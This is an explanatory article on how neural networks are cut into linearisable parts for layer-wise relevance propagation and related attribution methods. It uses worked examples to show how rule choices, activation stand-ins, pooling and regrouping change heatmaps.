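# Choosing how to decompose a neural network into linearisable parts, and why the choice changes the explanation

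## Why does a propagation method need the network cut into parts?

A propagation method explains a single output of a neural network. It takes a score, for instance the score for "cat" on one photograph, and passes it backward through the network until every input has a share, called its relevance. The relevances can be drawn over the photograph as a heatmap, usually with red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it. The best-known family of such methods is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Researchers have since applied LRP to language models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes using it to reduce how often models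 that read both pictures and text make things up.

Before a propagation method can pass relevance through a network, someone has to divide the network into parts, each with one rule for passing relevance on. This division is called the decomposition, or cut. It is needed because a score is easy to share out among the inputs of a linear function, but hard to share out for nearly any other function. The same network can be cut in several ways, so two people explaining the same output can get different heatmaps.

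### Sums and non-linear steps

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a non-linear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. In symbols, neuron $j$ computes

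$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

where the $a_i$ are its inputs, the $w_{ij}$ its weights and $b_j$ its bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they no longer change. Neurons sit side by side in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. VGG-16, an image classifier that turns up again and again in work on heatmaps, has 16 layers and 138 million weights. Its last layer produces one number per category, and that number is the score to explain.

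Suppose first that the whole model is a single weighted sum with no constant. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use a toy model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. If 100,000 dollars go into the first and 1,000 into the second, the result is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first and 10,000 from the second. This split is unambiguous because each input has its own term, the terms add up to the output, and withdrawing an investment lowers the output by exactly its term, regardless of the amount in the other.

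Even a constant complicates this slightly. If the model added a fixed 5,000 dollars, neither investment would have earned that money. In one example, Bach and colleagues spread the constant evenly over the inputs. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues leave it outside the shares and accept that the shares add up to the score only approximately.

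For a non-linear function, the effects of removing inputs one at a time may not add up to the output. Take a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, so that it outputs 2. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by only 2, because the ReLU keeps it from going below zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero instead raises the output by 1. The inputs' contributions are therefore 2 and −1, which add up to 1 rather than 2.

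The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. All of that output could be attributed to $x_1$, which set the value, or half to each input, since the output would be zero if either were zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found that their own method gives everything to $x_1$, while the Shapley-Shubik method, borrowed from the economics of cost-sharing, gives half to each. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. More generally, Ancona and colleagues noted that a single number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe how inputs act together. They also proved that five common methods, including leave-one-out, correctly predict the effect of removing any set of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, and that all five agree in that case.

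### Dividing the score piece by piece

One approach is to treat the network as linear near the input being explained, usually with a first-order Taylor expansion. This method takes a reference input where the score is zero, measures the slope of the score with respect to each input there, and multiplies each slope by the difference between the actual input and the reference. Samek and colleagues give three reasons why this works badly on a whole deep network. First, an image has so many pixels that a huge number of inputs score zero and could serve as the reference, but few of them resemble the training data. Second, the slopes of a deep network are erratic, an effect called "shattered gradients", so any explanation built from them is noisy. Third, a single linear expansion cannot capture how the network's prediction combines fine detail with overall shape.

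LRP avoids the single big approximation by making a great many small ones. A ReLU neuron is a simple thing, and for a given input it is either off, in which case it has no relevance to share, or on, in which case it simply *is* a weighted sum. So cut the network into its neurons or layers, begin with the score at the top, and let each part hand its relevance down to its own inputs. Write $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ above it. The plain proportional rule is then

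$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

The fraction is $i$'s share of the total input to $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance to be distributed from $j$ to its inputs. A neuron usually feeds several others, so the outer sum adds up the relevance it receives from each of them. Repeating this step layer by layer propagates the score back to the pixels.

Conservation is the requirement that the relevance entering a part equals the relevance leaving it:

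$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = f(x).$$

If conservation holds at every part, the heatmap adds up to the score. In practice it holds only approximately, because biases count among the contributions in the denominator and keep their share. For example, if the neuron above had a bias of 2, it would output 4. Under the plain rule, its inputs would receive 3 and −1, and the bias would keep the remaining 2.

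Bach and colleagues note that a division of relevance that satisfies conservation is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. In their counterexample, each input's share is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. For a neuron with contributions 3 and −1 and relevance 2, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to 2, but the second input gets positive relevance even though it lowered the neuron's value. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results.

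They also say that the proportional formula applies directly to any part of the form $g\big(\sum_i h_i(x_i)\big)$, that is, a sum in which every input has its own term, followed by any function $g$ of the total. Once the part's relevance is known, $g$ does not affect how that relevance is divided among the inputs. This is how LRP handles the non-linear step in an ordinary neuron. A part that multiplies two signals does not have this form, so someone must first decide what to replace it with.

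### One neuron under several rules

The proportional formula is only the simplest rule. The earlier neuron, with inputs 3 and 1 and weights +1 and −1, has contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2.

LRP-0 is the plain formula. The portions are 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance, so the shares are (3, −1), the same as the terms of the weighted sum. When a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, the shares can become very large. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1, they would be 300 and −299. LRP-epsilon limits this by adding a small constant, with the sign of the total, to the denominator. With a constant of 0.5, the original neuron passes on 2.4 and −0.8, and the constant absorbs the remaining 0.4.

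The positive-only rule, or z-plus, ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones, which gives (2, 0). According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), it is the same rule as Excitation Backprop, which is derived differently. The alpha-beta rule divides $\alpha$ times the relevance among the inputs with positive contributions and $-\beta$ times the relevance among those with negative contributions, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ so that the shares add up to the original relevance. For $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the result is (4, −2). (Bach and colleagues write the same rule with $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their beta is negative here.) Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule.

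The gamma rule is a compromise between proportional sharing and the positive-only rule. It replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma w^+$, where $w^+$ is $w$ if positive and zero otherwise, and then shares proportionally. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive weight doubles, the contributions become 6 and −1, and the shares are 6/5 and −1/5 of 2, or (2.4, −0.4). As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches that of the positive-only rule.

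Samek and colleagues connect most of these rules to the Taylor expansion, applied to one neuron at a time. Each rule amounts to comparing the neuron's actual inputs with reference inputs. The reference inputs are easy to work out for this neuron.

| Rule | Share of first input | Share of second input | Total | Reference inputs that give these shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | (0, 0) |
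| LRP-epsilon, constant 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Positive-only | 2 | 0 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | (−1, −1) |
| Gamma, with gamma 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 | (0.6, 0.6) |

The rules give different results because they use different reference points for the neuron. The alpha-2-beta-1 row is unusual because its reference has negative inputs, which no ReLU neuron in the layer below could output. Samek and colleagues also list the alpha-beta rule as outside the Taylor scheme except when $\alpha = 1$.

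LRP-0 reproduces the undisputed division of a weighted sum, but its problems appear over many layers. Samek and colleagues report that it follows the network's slopes closely and so becomes noisy in deep networks, and they recommend it only for simple functions such as the very top layers. The other rules give up the exact division at each neuron to try to produce a steadier heatmap.

### Three neighbouring methods

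LRP has close relatives, and much of the evidence about decompositions comes from comparing them.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Ancona and colleagues prove that it gives the same result as LRP-epsilon with a negligible constant if the network's only non-linear steps are ReLUs.

*Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, often a black image. It averages the slope along the straight line between them and multiplies by the difference:

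$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

The shares add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Neither this method nor gradient times input needs the network cut into parts, because both depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, and they criticise LRP and DeepLIFT for lacking it.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced *DeepLIFT* in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). It is a propagation method, like LRP, but it passes back differences. It runs the network on a reference input, records every neuron's activation, and then explains how far the actual activations differ from the reference ones. At a non-linear step, its Rescale rule replaces the slope that a gradient method would use with the change in the step's output divided by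 the change in its input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that this amounts to applying integrated gradients one layer at a time.

A one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how the three methods differ. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input attributes 0 to $x$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of that line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 attributes the full change in output, 1, to $x$. DeepLIFT also attributes 1 to $x$. The quantity inside the maximum changes by −2 and the maximum itself by −1, so DeepLIFT uses their ratio, 0.5, in place of the zero slope.

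### Where to cut, and which rule to use

Anyone who applies LRP or DeepLIFT decides where each part of the network begins and ends, and which rule each part follows. The literature often conflates these two decisions, but they are worth separating because changing either one alone can alter the heatmap.

Changing the propagation rule can change the explanation even when the network and its parts stay the same. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with the minimum function, built as a small network, $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a reference of zero, their Rescale rule assigns the whole output to $x_1$. Their second rule, RevealCancel, assigns half to each input because it averages the effects of the positive and negative contributions over the two orders in which they could be added.

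The effect is easy to see on a full-sized network. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) ran VGG-16 on a photograph containing both a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, and produced a heatmap for each animal. With the alpha-beta rule in every layer, the two heatmaps highlighted much the same regions, so they revealed little about what made the network favour "cat" over "dog". With LRP-0 in every layer, the heatmaps were too intricate to read. The heatmaps did separate the animals when the rules were mixed, with LRP-epsilon or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, while a convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. Mixing rules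 in this way depends on how the network is cut, because a layer can be given its own rule only after deciding what counts as a layer.

The best mixture of rules depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits with RevealCancel throughout, but on simulated DNA sequences they found less noise when they used RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers.

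Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this sort makes assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices that authors should report, which include the rule for conserving relevance but not where to cut the network.

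But the cut can change even when every rule stays the same. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that, after training, only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed numbers. We can treat this layer as a separate part or first merge it into the neighbouring weighted sum, a rewriting called canonization. The network computes the same function either way, but merging means that the positive-only rule is applied to one sum instead of two steps, and conservation does not guarantee that the two sets of shares will match.

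## How are convolutions, activations and pooling layers made linear?

Most of the arithmetic in an image network is already linear. Convolutions, average pooling and additions are weighted sums, so a propagation method can share relevance through them as it does through a single neuron. Activations and max pooling are nonlinear, so each has to be replaced with a linear map for the one input being explained. There is usually more than one possible map, and the choice can change the size of a neuron's contribution and sometimes its sign.

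### Convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image. At each position it outputs the weighted sum of the pixels underneath. Take a 3×3 image with pixels $p_1$ to $p_9$, numbered row by row, and a 2×2 kernel with $a$ and $b$ in its top row and $c$ and $d$ in its bottom row. The kernel fits in four positions. With the pixels stacked in one column, the whole operation is a matrix multiplication:

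$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & 0 & c & d & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & a & b & 0 & c & d & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & a & b & 0 & c & d & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & a & b & 0 & c & d \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p_1\\ \vdots\\ p_9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix is an ordinary neuron with a weight of zero on most pixels, and the same four weights recur in every row. Every LRP rule for a fully connected layer therefore also applies to a convolution. Each column shows which outputs a pixel feeds, and so which outputs it receives relevance from. The corner pixel $p_1$ feeds one output, while the centre pixel $p_5$ feeds all four and receives relevance from each. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) describes the same construction for a 5×5 image, where the matrix has 16 rows and 25 columns.

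The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step, and a larger stride removes rows from the matrix. *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2×2 kernel with a stride of 2 on a 4×4 image. The matrix has 4 rows instead of the 9 it would have with a stride of 1, and each of its 16 columns holds a single weight, so every pixel feeds one output. But with a 3×3 kernel and a stride of 2, pixels away from the edge feed one, two or four outputs, depending on their position. Even if all the pixels, weights and output relevances were equal, the heatmap would show a grid caused by the layer's geometry, not by the picture.

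Padding surrounds the image with a border of zeros so that the kernel can extend past the edge. This adds rows to the matrix, which leave out the weights that fall on the border. With one ring of zeros around the 3×3 image, the matrix has 16 rows, the first of which contains only $d$, in the column for $p_1$. The proportional rules give no relevance to an input of zero, so counting the border as part of the input does not change their results. However, a rule that depends on the weights alone, such as the w-squared rule described below, would assign some relevance to the border.

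Software never builds these matrices, because working with the kernel directly takes far less computation. For the first layer of VGG-16, the matrix would have nearly half a trillion entries, filled from only 1,728 distinct weights.

### Four stand-ins for an activation

An activation takes one number, the neuron's total $z$, and returns $f(z)$. Linearising it means choosing a slope to use in its place. Ancona and colleagues showed that several well-known methods differ only in this choice. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the weights and slopes along every path from the output to an input, then adds the products. LRP-epsilon and DeepLIFT use the same computation but replace the slope at each activation with another number.

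The *tangent* is the slope $f'(z)$, and using it gives gradient times input. The *ratio* is $f(z)/z$, the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's actual point on the curve. LRP-0 in effect uses the ratio, because it passes a neuron's relevance through the activation unchanged. The *secant*, used by DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, is the slope of the line from a reference point $z_0$ to the actual one, $\big(f(z)-f(z_0)\big)/(z-z_0)$. When the two points are very close, the secant approaches the tangent, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend switching to the gradient there to avoid dividing by a tiny number. A *Taylor expansion* uses the slope at another chosen point.

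All four can differ on a smooth curve. SiLU, also called swish, is a common activation in language models. It is defined as $f(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, where the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises from 0 to 1. At $z=1$ the sigmoid is 0.731, so the activation outputs 0.731.

| Stand-in at $z = 1$ | Slope | Slope times change in input | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 0.928 | 0.928 | A constant of −0.197 |
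| Ratio | 0.731 | 0.731 | Nothing |
| Secant from $z_0 = 0$ | 0.731 | 0.731 | Nothing |
| Secant from $z_0 = -1$ | 0.500 | 1.000 | Nothing, but the quantity explained is the rise from −0.269 |
| Taylor expansion at $z = 0$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | An error of 0.231 |

Multiplying the input by the tangent's slope gives more than the neuron's output, so a negative constant has to correct the excess. Using the ratio of output to input as the slope gives the output exactly, with no constant. For this function the ratio is the sigmoid, so using it amounts to holding the sigmoid factor fixed, as some methods do with gates.

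The disagreement is worse at the more negative input $z=-2$, where the output is −0.238. The curve has passed its lowest point and is climbing back towards zero as $z$ falls, so the tangent slope is negative, about −0.091, while the ratio is 0.119. Multiplied by the input, the tangent gives a contribution of +0.182 and the ratio gives −0.238. Both answers are defensible, since the tangent shows that a small increase in $z$ would lower the output, while the ratio reproduces the output itself. But a heatmap built from tangents would colour this neuron's inputs with the opposite sign from one built from ratios.

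The ratio works only if the curve passes through the origin. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at $z=0$, so the ratio is about 50 at $z=0.01$ and about 500 at $z=0.001$. The secant from zero stays near 0.25 in both cases. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon failed to produce meaningful heatmaps on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that also misses the origin). They suspected that these huge ratios were the cause, since the relevance was concentrated on a few inputs.

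### ReLU, and what a bias does

For ReLU, the tangent and the ratio are both 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative. If the network also has no biases, the secant from an all-zero input gives the same values, because that input makes every neuron's total zero and so the secant starts at the origin.

A bias changes a neuron's total at the reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a neuron with a bias of −10, which outputs $\max(0, x-10)$. At $x=12$ the output is 2 and the tangent has slope 1, so gradient times input attributes 12 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. For DeepLIFT with a reference of $x=0$, the total rises from −10 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 2. The secant therefore has slope 2/12, and $x$ gets 2. Gradient times input attributes nothing to $x$ just below $x=10$ and about 10 just above it, even though the output has hardly changed. DeepLIFT's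 attribution increases continuously from zero as $x$ passes 10.

The ratio matches the tangent here only because the total includes the bias. If the bias and the activation were in the same part, so that the part mapped $x$ to $\max(0,x-10)$, the ratio would also be 2/12.

The tangent and the secant can agree even when the neuron has a bias. With a bias of +10 and $x=2$, the neuron is on at both the reference and the actual input, so both slopes are 1. The slopes differ when the reference and the input lie on opposite sides of the ReLU's kink. This also happens when the neuron is on at the reference and off at the actual input. If the bias is 3 and the input contributes −5, the neuron is off, so the tangent slope is 0 and the input gets no relevance. But the neuron's output was 3 at the reference, so the secant slope is 3/5 and the input gets a relevance of −3, because it switched the neuron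 off.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a more general result for methods that meet three conditions: the shares add up to the change in output from a baseline, an input that never affects the output gets no share, and the explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. On a smooth function, any such method equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the function, the remainder is limited by how strongly the function curves. A ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, which is why the results in the examples above depended on whether a kink lay between the input and the baseline.

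### Root points

A Taylor expansion needs a point to expand around, and a neuron with several inputs has many possible points. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) proposed expanding around a *root point*, an input at which the function is zero, so that the expansion has no constant term. A good root point should remove whatever made the neuron fire while changing the input as little as possible. In the paper's illustration, the root point for a photograph of a building is the same photograph with the building blurred out.

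Finding such an image for a whole network is hard, but for one ReLU neuron it is easy. Its roots are the inputs for which the weighted sum plus the bias is exactly zero. If $\tilde{x}$ is the chosen root and the neuron's relevance equals its output, input $i$ gets

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

In the bias example, the root of $\max(0, x-10)$ is $x=10$, so at $x=12$ the input's attribution is $12-10=2$, which matches DeepLIFT. Gradient times input corresponds to expanding around $x=0$ with the slope the neuron has when it is on, even though the neuron is off at $x=0$.

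With two inputs, the roots form a line, and the choice of root on that line determines each input's share. For the neuron from the previous section, with inputs 3 and 1, weights +1 and −1, and an output of 2, the roots are all the points where the two inputs are equal. The nearest root is (2, 2), which gives each input a share of 1. Choosing the nearest root gives the *w-squared rule*, named for its shares, which are proportional to the squared weights. Montavon and colleagues intended this rule for inputs that can take any value. For inputs from a ReLU layer, which cannot be negative, the recommended search changes only the inputs with positive weights and arrives at (1, 1), the reference point of the positive-only rule.

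The *box rule* is for pixels, whose values have both a lower and an upper limit. It searches from the actual input towards the least favourable one possible, where inputs with positive weights have their lowest value and inputs with negative weights their highest. If both inputs can range from 0 to 5, the search runs from (3, 1) towards (0, 5), meets the line of roots at about (2.14, 2.14), and gives shares of 0.86 and 1.14. The second input now has the larger share, even though its term in the weighted sum is negative, because its value was low compared with the possible 5 and this helped the neuron fire. In the same way, a dark pixel can be evidence for a digit if ink there would have counted against it.

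Using these rules in a deep network requires one more assumption. The relevance of a hidden neuron is a complicated function of the layer below, because it depends on all the layers above, so Samek and colleagues approximate it as the neuron's activation multiplied by a constant. The single-neuron rules then apply at every layer without a search for root points.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether the theory supports this. They proved that a root point is valid only if it lies in the same *linear region* as the actual input, meaning the surrounding set of inputs over which the network's slope is constant. The rules do not ensure that it does. In a small three-layer test network, each of the four rules they tried placed some root points outside the region.

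Their other objection is to how freely the root points can be chosen. The expansion at one layer uses the derivative of the relevance found at the layer above, which depends partly on how the root point changes with the layer's input. If the root points don't change when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root point, the kind of explanation that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If they do change, the result depends on how, and the theory hardly restricts this. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could then justify any explanation. Switching to smooth activations would not help much, because each layer would then introduce higher-order derivatives.

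This undermines the claim that LRP's rules are reliable because they follow from Taylor's theorem. It doesn't settle whether the heatmaps are good, since the rules used in practice are based on the constant-multiplier approximation rather than the exact recursion.

### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising each small window of neurons with one number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the rules for linear layers apply unchanged. For sum pooling, Montavon and colleagues derive each neuron's share of the relevance from a root point, where the sum is zero. Because the inputs cannot be negative, they must all be zero at that point, and each neuron gets relevance in proportion to its activation.

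Max pooling outputs the largest number in the window. It is also exactly linear for a given input, and Li and colleagues write it as a matrix in which every row has a single 1, in the column of the neuron with the largest activation. Propagating relevance through this matrix sends all of it to that neuron. Samek and colleagues describe this winner-take-all scheme as one way to handle the layer. A tutorial from TU Berlin instead suggests treating max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. The proportional rule then gives every neuron in the window a share of the relevance that matches its activation.

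Suppose a max-pooling window contains 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the relevance to share is 5. Winner-take-all gives (5, 0, 0, 0) and proportional sharing gives (2.5, 2, 0.5, 0). Some software offers an equal split, which would give each neuron 1.25, including the one that output 0. Winner-take-all agrees with the gradient, since a small change to any other neuron would not affect the output. But if the top two values were 5.00 and 4.99, a tiny change in the image could move all the relevance from one neuron to the other. Winner-take-all also overstates the top neuron's individual contribution, because without that neuron the output would have fallen only to 4.

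The Shapley-Shubik method averages the effect of adding each neuron over all the orders in which the neurons could be added. For this window it gives about (2.83, 1.83, 0.33, 0), much closer to the proportional shares than to winner-take-all. So there is a reason to share relevance besides getting smoother pictures. Sharing also blurs the heatmap, though, because it spreads relevance across the window that winner-take-all would assign to one location.

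### Skip connections

In a residual network (ResNet), a skip connection adds the input $x$ of a block of layers to the block's output $F(x)$, giving $F(x) + x$. Li and colleagues note that once the block has been linearised as $Wx + b$, this addition only changes the matrix from $W$ to $W + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

At an addition, the plain rule divides relevance in proportion to the two terms being added. If a neuron's value is 3 on the skip connection and the block adds 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 for the skip connection and 1 for the block. The block's share passes back through its layers, while the skip connection's share goes directly to the block's input, where the two shares are added together.

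A block can also subtract from the skip connection. If the skip connection carries 3 and the block outputs −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 30 and −29. A slightly different image could reverse the sign of the sum, and with it the signs of both shares. LRP-0 has this known weakness whenever contributions nearly cancel, but here it can occur at every block. In the forum thread *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in PyTorch*, a programmer who had applied LRP to ResNets mentions "continuity issues with the residual connections" when the method is used without constraints. LRP-epsilon dampens the effect. Applied to the two branches, the positive-only rule would remove it by giving all the relevance to the skip connection, but this would hide that the block had almost cancelled it.

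### Local renormalisation

None of these layers divides one signal by another. Some older image networks contain a layer that does. Local renormalisation scales down a neuron when its neighbours are strongly active:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\big(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^c},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are fixed numbers and the sum runs over the neuron and its neighbours. The neighbours affect the result only by changing the denominator, so they have no terms of their own from which to read off their shares.

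The simplest solution is to hold the denominator fixed. The layer then merely rescales $x_k$, and all the relevance passes to that neuron. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, used this as their baseline and proposed a Taylor expansion as an alternative. They considered two points, the actual input and an input where $x_k$ is unchanged but all its neighbours are zero. Taking the slopes at the second point would be useless, because the slope with respect to each neighbour is zero there, and the neighbours would again get nothing. So they took the slopes at the actual input and used the other point as the thing to compare it with:

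$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1+b x_k^2)^c} \;-\; 2bc\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{x_k x_j^2}{\big(1+b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^{c+1}}.$$

The term before the minus sign is what the neuron would output alone, and each term in the sum is a neighbour's suppressing effect. With $b=c=1$, $x_k=1$ and one neighbour that also equals 1, the true output is 0.333. The approximation gives 0.5 for the neuron and −0.222 for the neighbour, or 0.278 in total. After rescaling to conserve relevance, the neuron receives 1.8 times the incoming relevance and the neighbour receives −0.8 times. Under the baseline, the neuron receives all of the relevance and the neighbour receives none.

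Binder and colleagues tested both versions by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measuring the area under the curve of the score as it fell. A smaller area means the important pixels came earlier in the heatmap's ranking. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the expansion reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with LRP-epsilon and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the alpha-2-beta-1 rule.

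On two sets of larger photographs, ImageNet and MIT Places, the benefit depended on the rule used in the other layers. With LRP-epsilon and a constant of 1, the expansion lowered the area by 35.84 on ImageNet and 33.13 on MIT Places. With a constant of 100, it raised the area by 8.47 and 5.34. With the alpha-beta rules, it changed the area by at most 2 in either direction. A large constant or an alpha-beta rule already smooths the heatmap, which may hide the finer shares from the expansion. A stand-in for one layer therefore cannot be judged without knowing the rules used in the layers around it. The same choice between freezing a denominator and expanding it also arises in the normalisation and softmax steps of transformers.

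### The whole network as one part

For a network built from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, there is an alternative to all this cutting. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and each max pooling window has a winner. With those states fixed, only linear steps remain, and their matrices multiply into one. The entire network becomes

$$F(x) = Wx + b,$$

an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved that this holds exactly, up to any final softmax, and that the same $W$ and $b$ apply to every input with the same pattern of states. Those inputs fill a convex region with flat sides. So the coarsest possible cut has a single part, and it involves no approximation at all.

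(With smooth activations the affine form is no longer unique. Li and colleagues rescale each neuron by a factor that reproduces its output, which is the ratio again. Tangents would give a different $W$ and a different $b$.)

The row of $W$ for the chosen category is the gradient of its score, and multiplying each weight by its pixel gives gradient times input. The resulting heatmap shows only how much each pixel adds to the score when the neurons' on and off states are held fixed. It leaves out how the image put the neurons into those states. In the network for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the larger input gets a value of zero, even though the network outputs the other input because this one is larger.

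An explanation that leaves out $b$ can miss most of what determines the output. Li and colleagues computed $Wx$ and $b$ for each image and tested how well each could classify the image alone. On small networks for handwritten digits, $Wx$ was right for 98% to 99% of the images and $b$ for less than a fifth. On ImageNet, $b$ was more accurate than $Wx$.

| Network on ImageNet | Full model | $Wx$ alone | $b$ alone |
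|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 3% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 6% | 59% |
| ResNet-152 | 79% | 6% | 64% |

The term $b$ can help recognise an image because it is constant only within one region. It is the sum of all the layers' fixed biases, which in these ResNets come mostly from batch normalisation, each multiplied by the matrices of the layers above it. Those matrices depend on which neurons the image activated, so $b$ carries information about the image that a heatmap of $Wx$ doesn't show.

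The regions are also small. Sixt and Landgraf note that, in the worst case, their number grows exponentially with the network's depth. An exact description of one region may be of little use for an image that differs only slightly, which is partly why gradient-based heatmaps of deep networks look noisy.

Splitting the network into smaller parts does not solve this by itself. If each neuron is its own part and follows LRP-0, the result is still gradient times input, because the ratio and the tangent are the same at every ReLU. But a finer split allows other rules, such as the gamma rule or the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, which give a steadier heatmap.

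Rules that keep only positive contributions can make heatmaps too steady. Sixt and Landgraf, citing earlier work by Sixt and others, explain that such a rule multiplies relevance by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer. As more of these matrices are multiplied together, their product soon maps almost any starting relevance to the same pattern of pixels. Randomising the network's last layer left such heatmaps unchanged. This convergence helps explain why VGG-16's heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" looked so alike when every layer used the alpha-beta rule, and why practitioners reserve LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon for the layers near the output.

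## When does regrouping the same arithmetic change the scores?

Two networks are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. An explanation method has *implementation invariance* if it always gives functionally equivalent networks identical explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom in 2017. Their earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), presents a pair of equivalent networks for which LRP, DeepLIFT and two other propagation methods each give different explanations. People disagree about whether methods should have to satisfy the axiom, but we can check which ones do by arithmetic.

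Regrouping can change the scores when it merges two layers into one, splits one layer into two, or moves a constant from one neuron to another. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves each neuron's score the same. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the scores unchanged under LRP-0, the positive-only rule and the gamma rule, because the neuron's contributions to the next layer stay the same. LRP-epsilon scores change slightly, because the neuron's total doubles but the constant added to it does not.

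### Slopes and ratios

Regrouping the arithmetic doesn't change gradients, because of the chain rule. If $x$ feeds $h$ and $h$ feeds $y$, the slope of $y$ with respect to $x$ is the slope of $y$ with respect to $h$ times the slope of $h$ with respect to $x$. Summing these products over all the paths gives the slope of the whole function, which someone could also find by changing $x$ slightly and measuring $y$, without knowing that $h$ exists. Gradient times input and integrated gradients use no other information about the network, so regrouping doesn't change them either.

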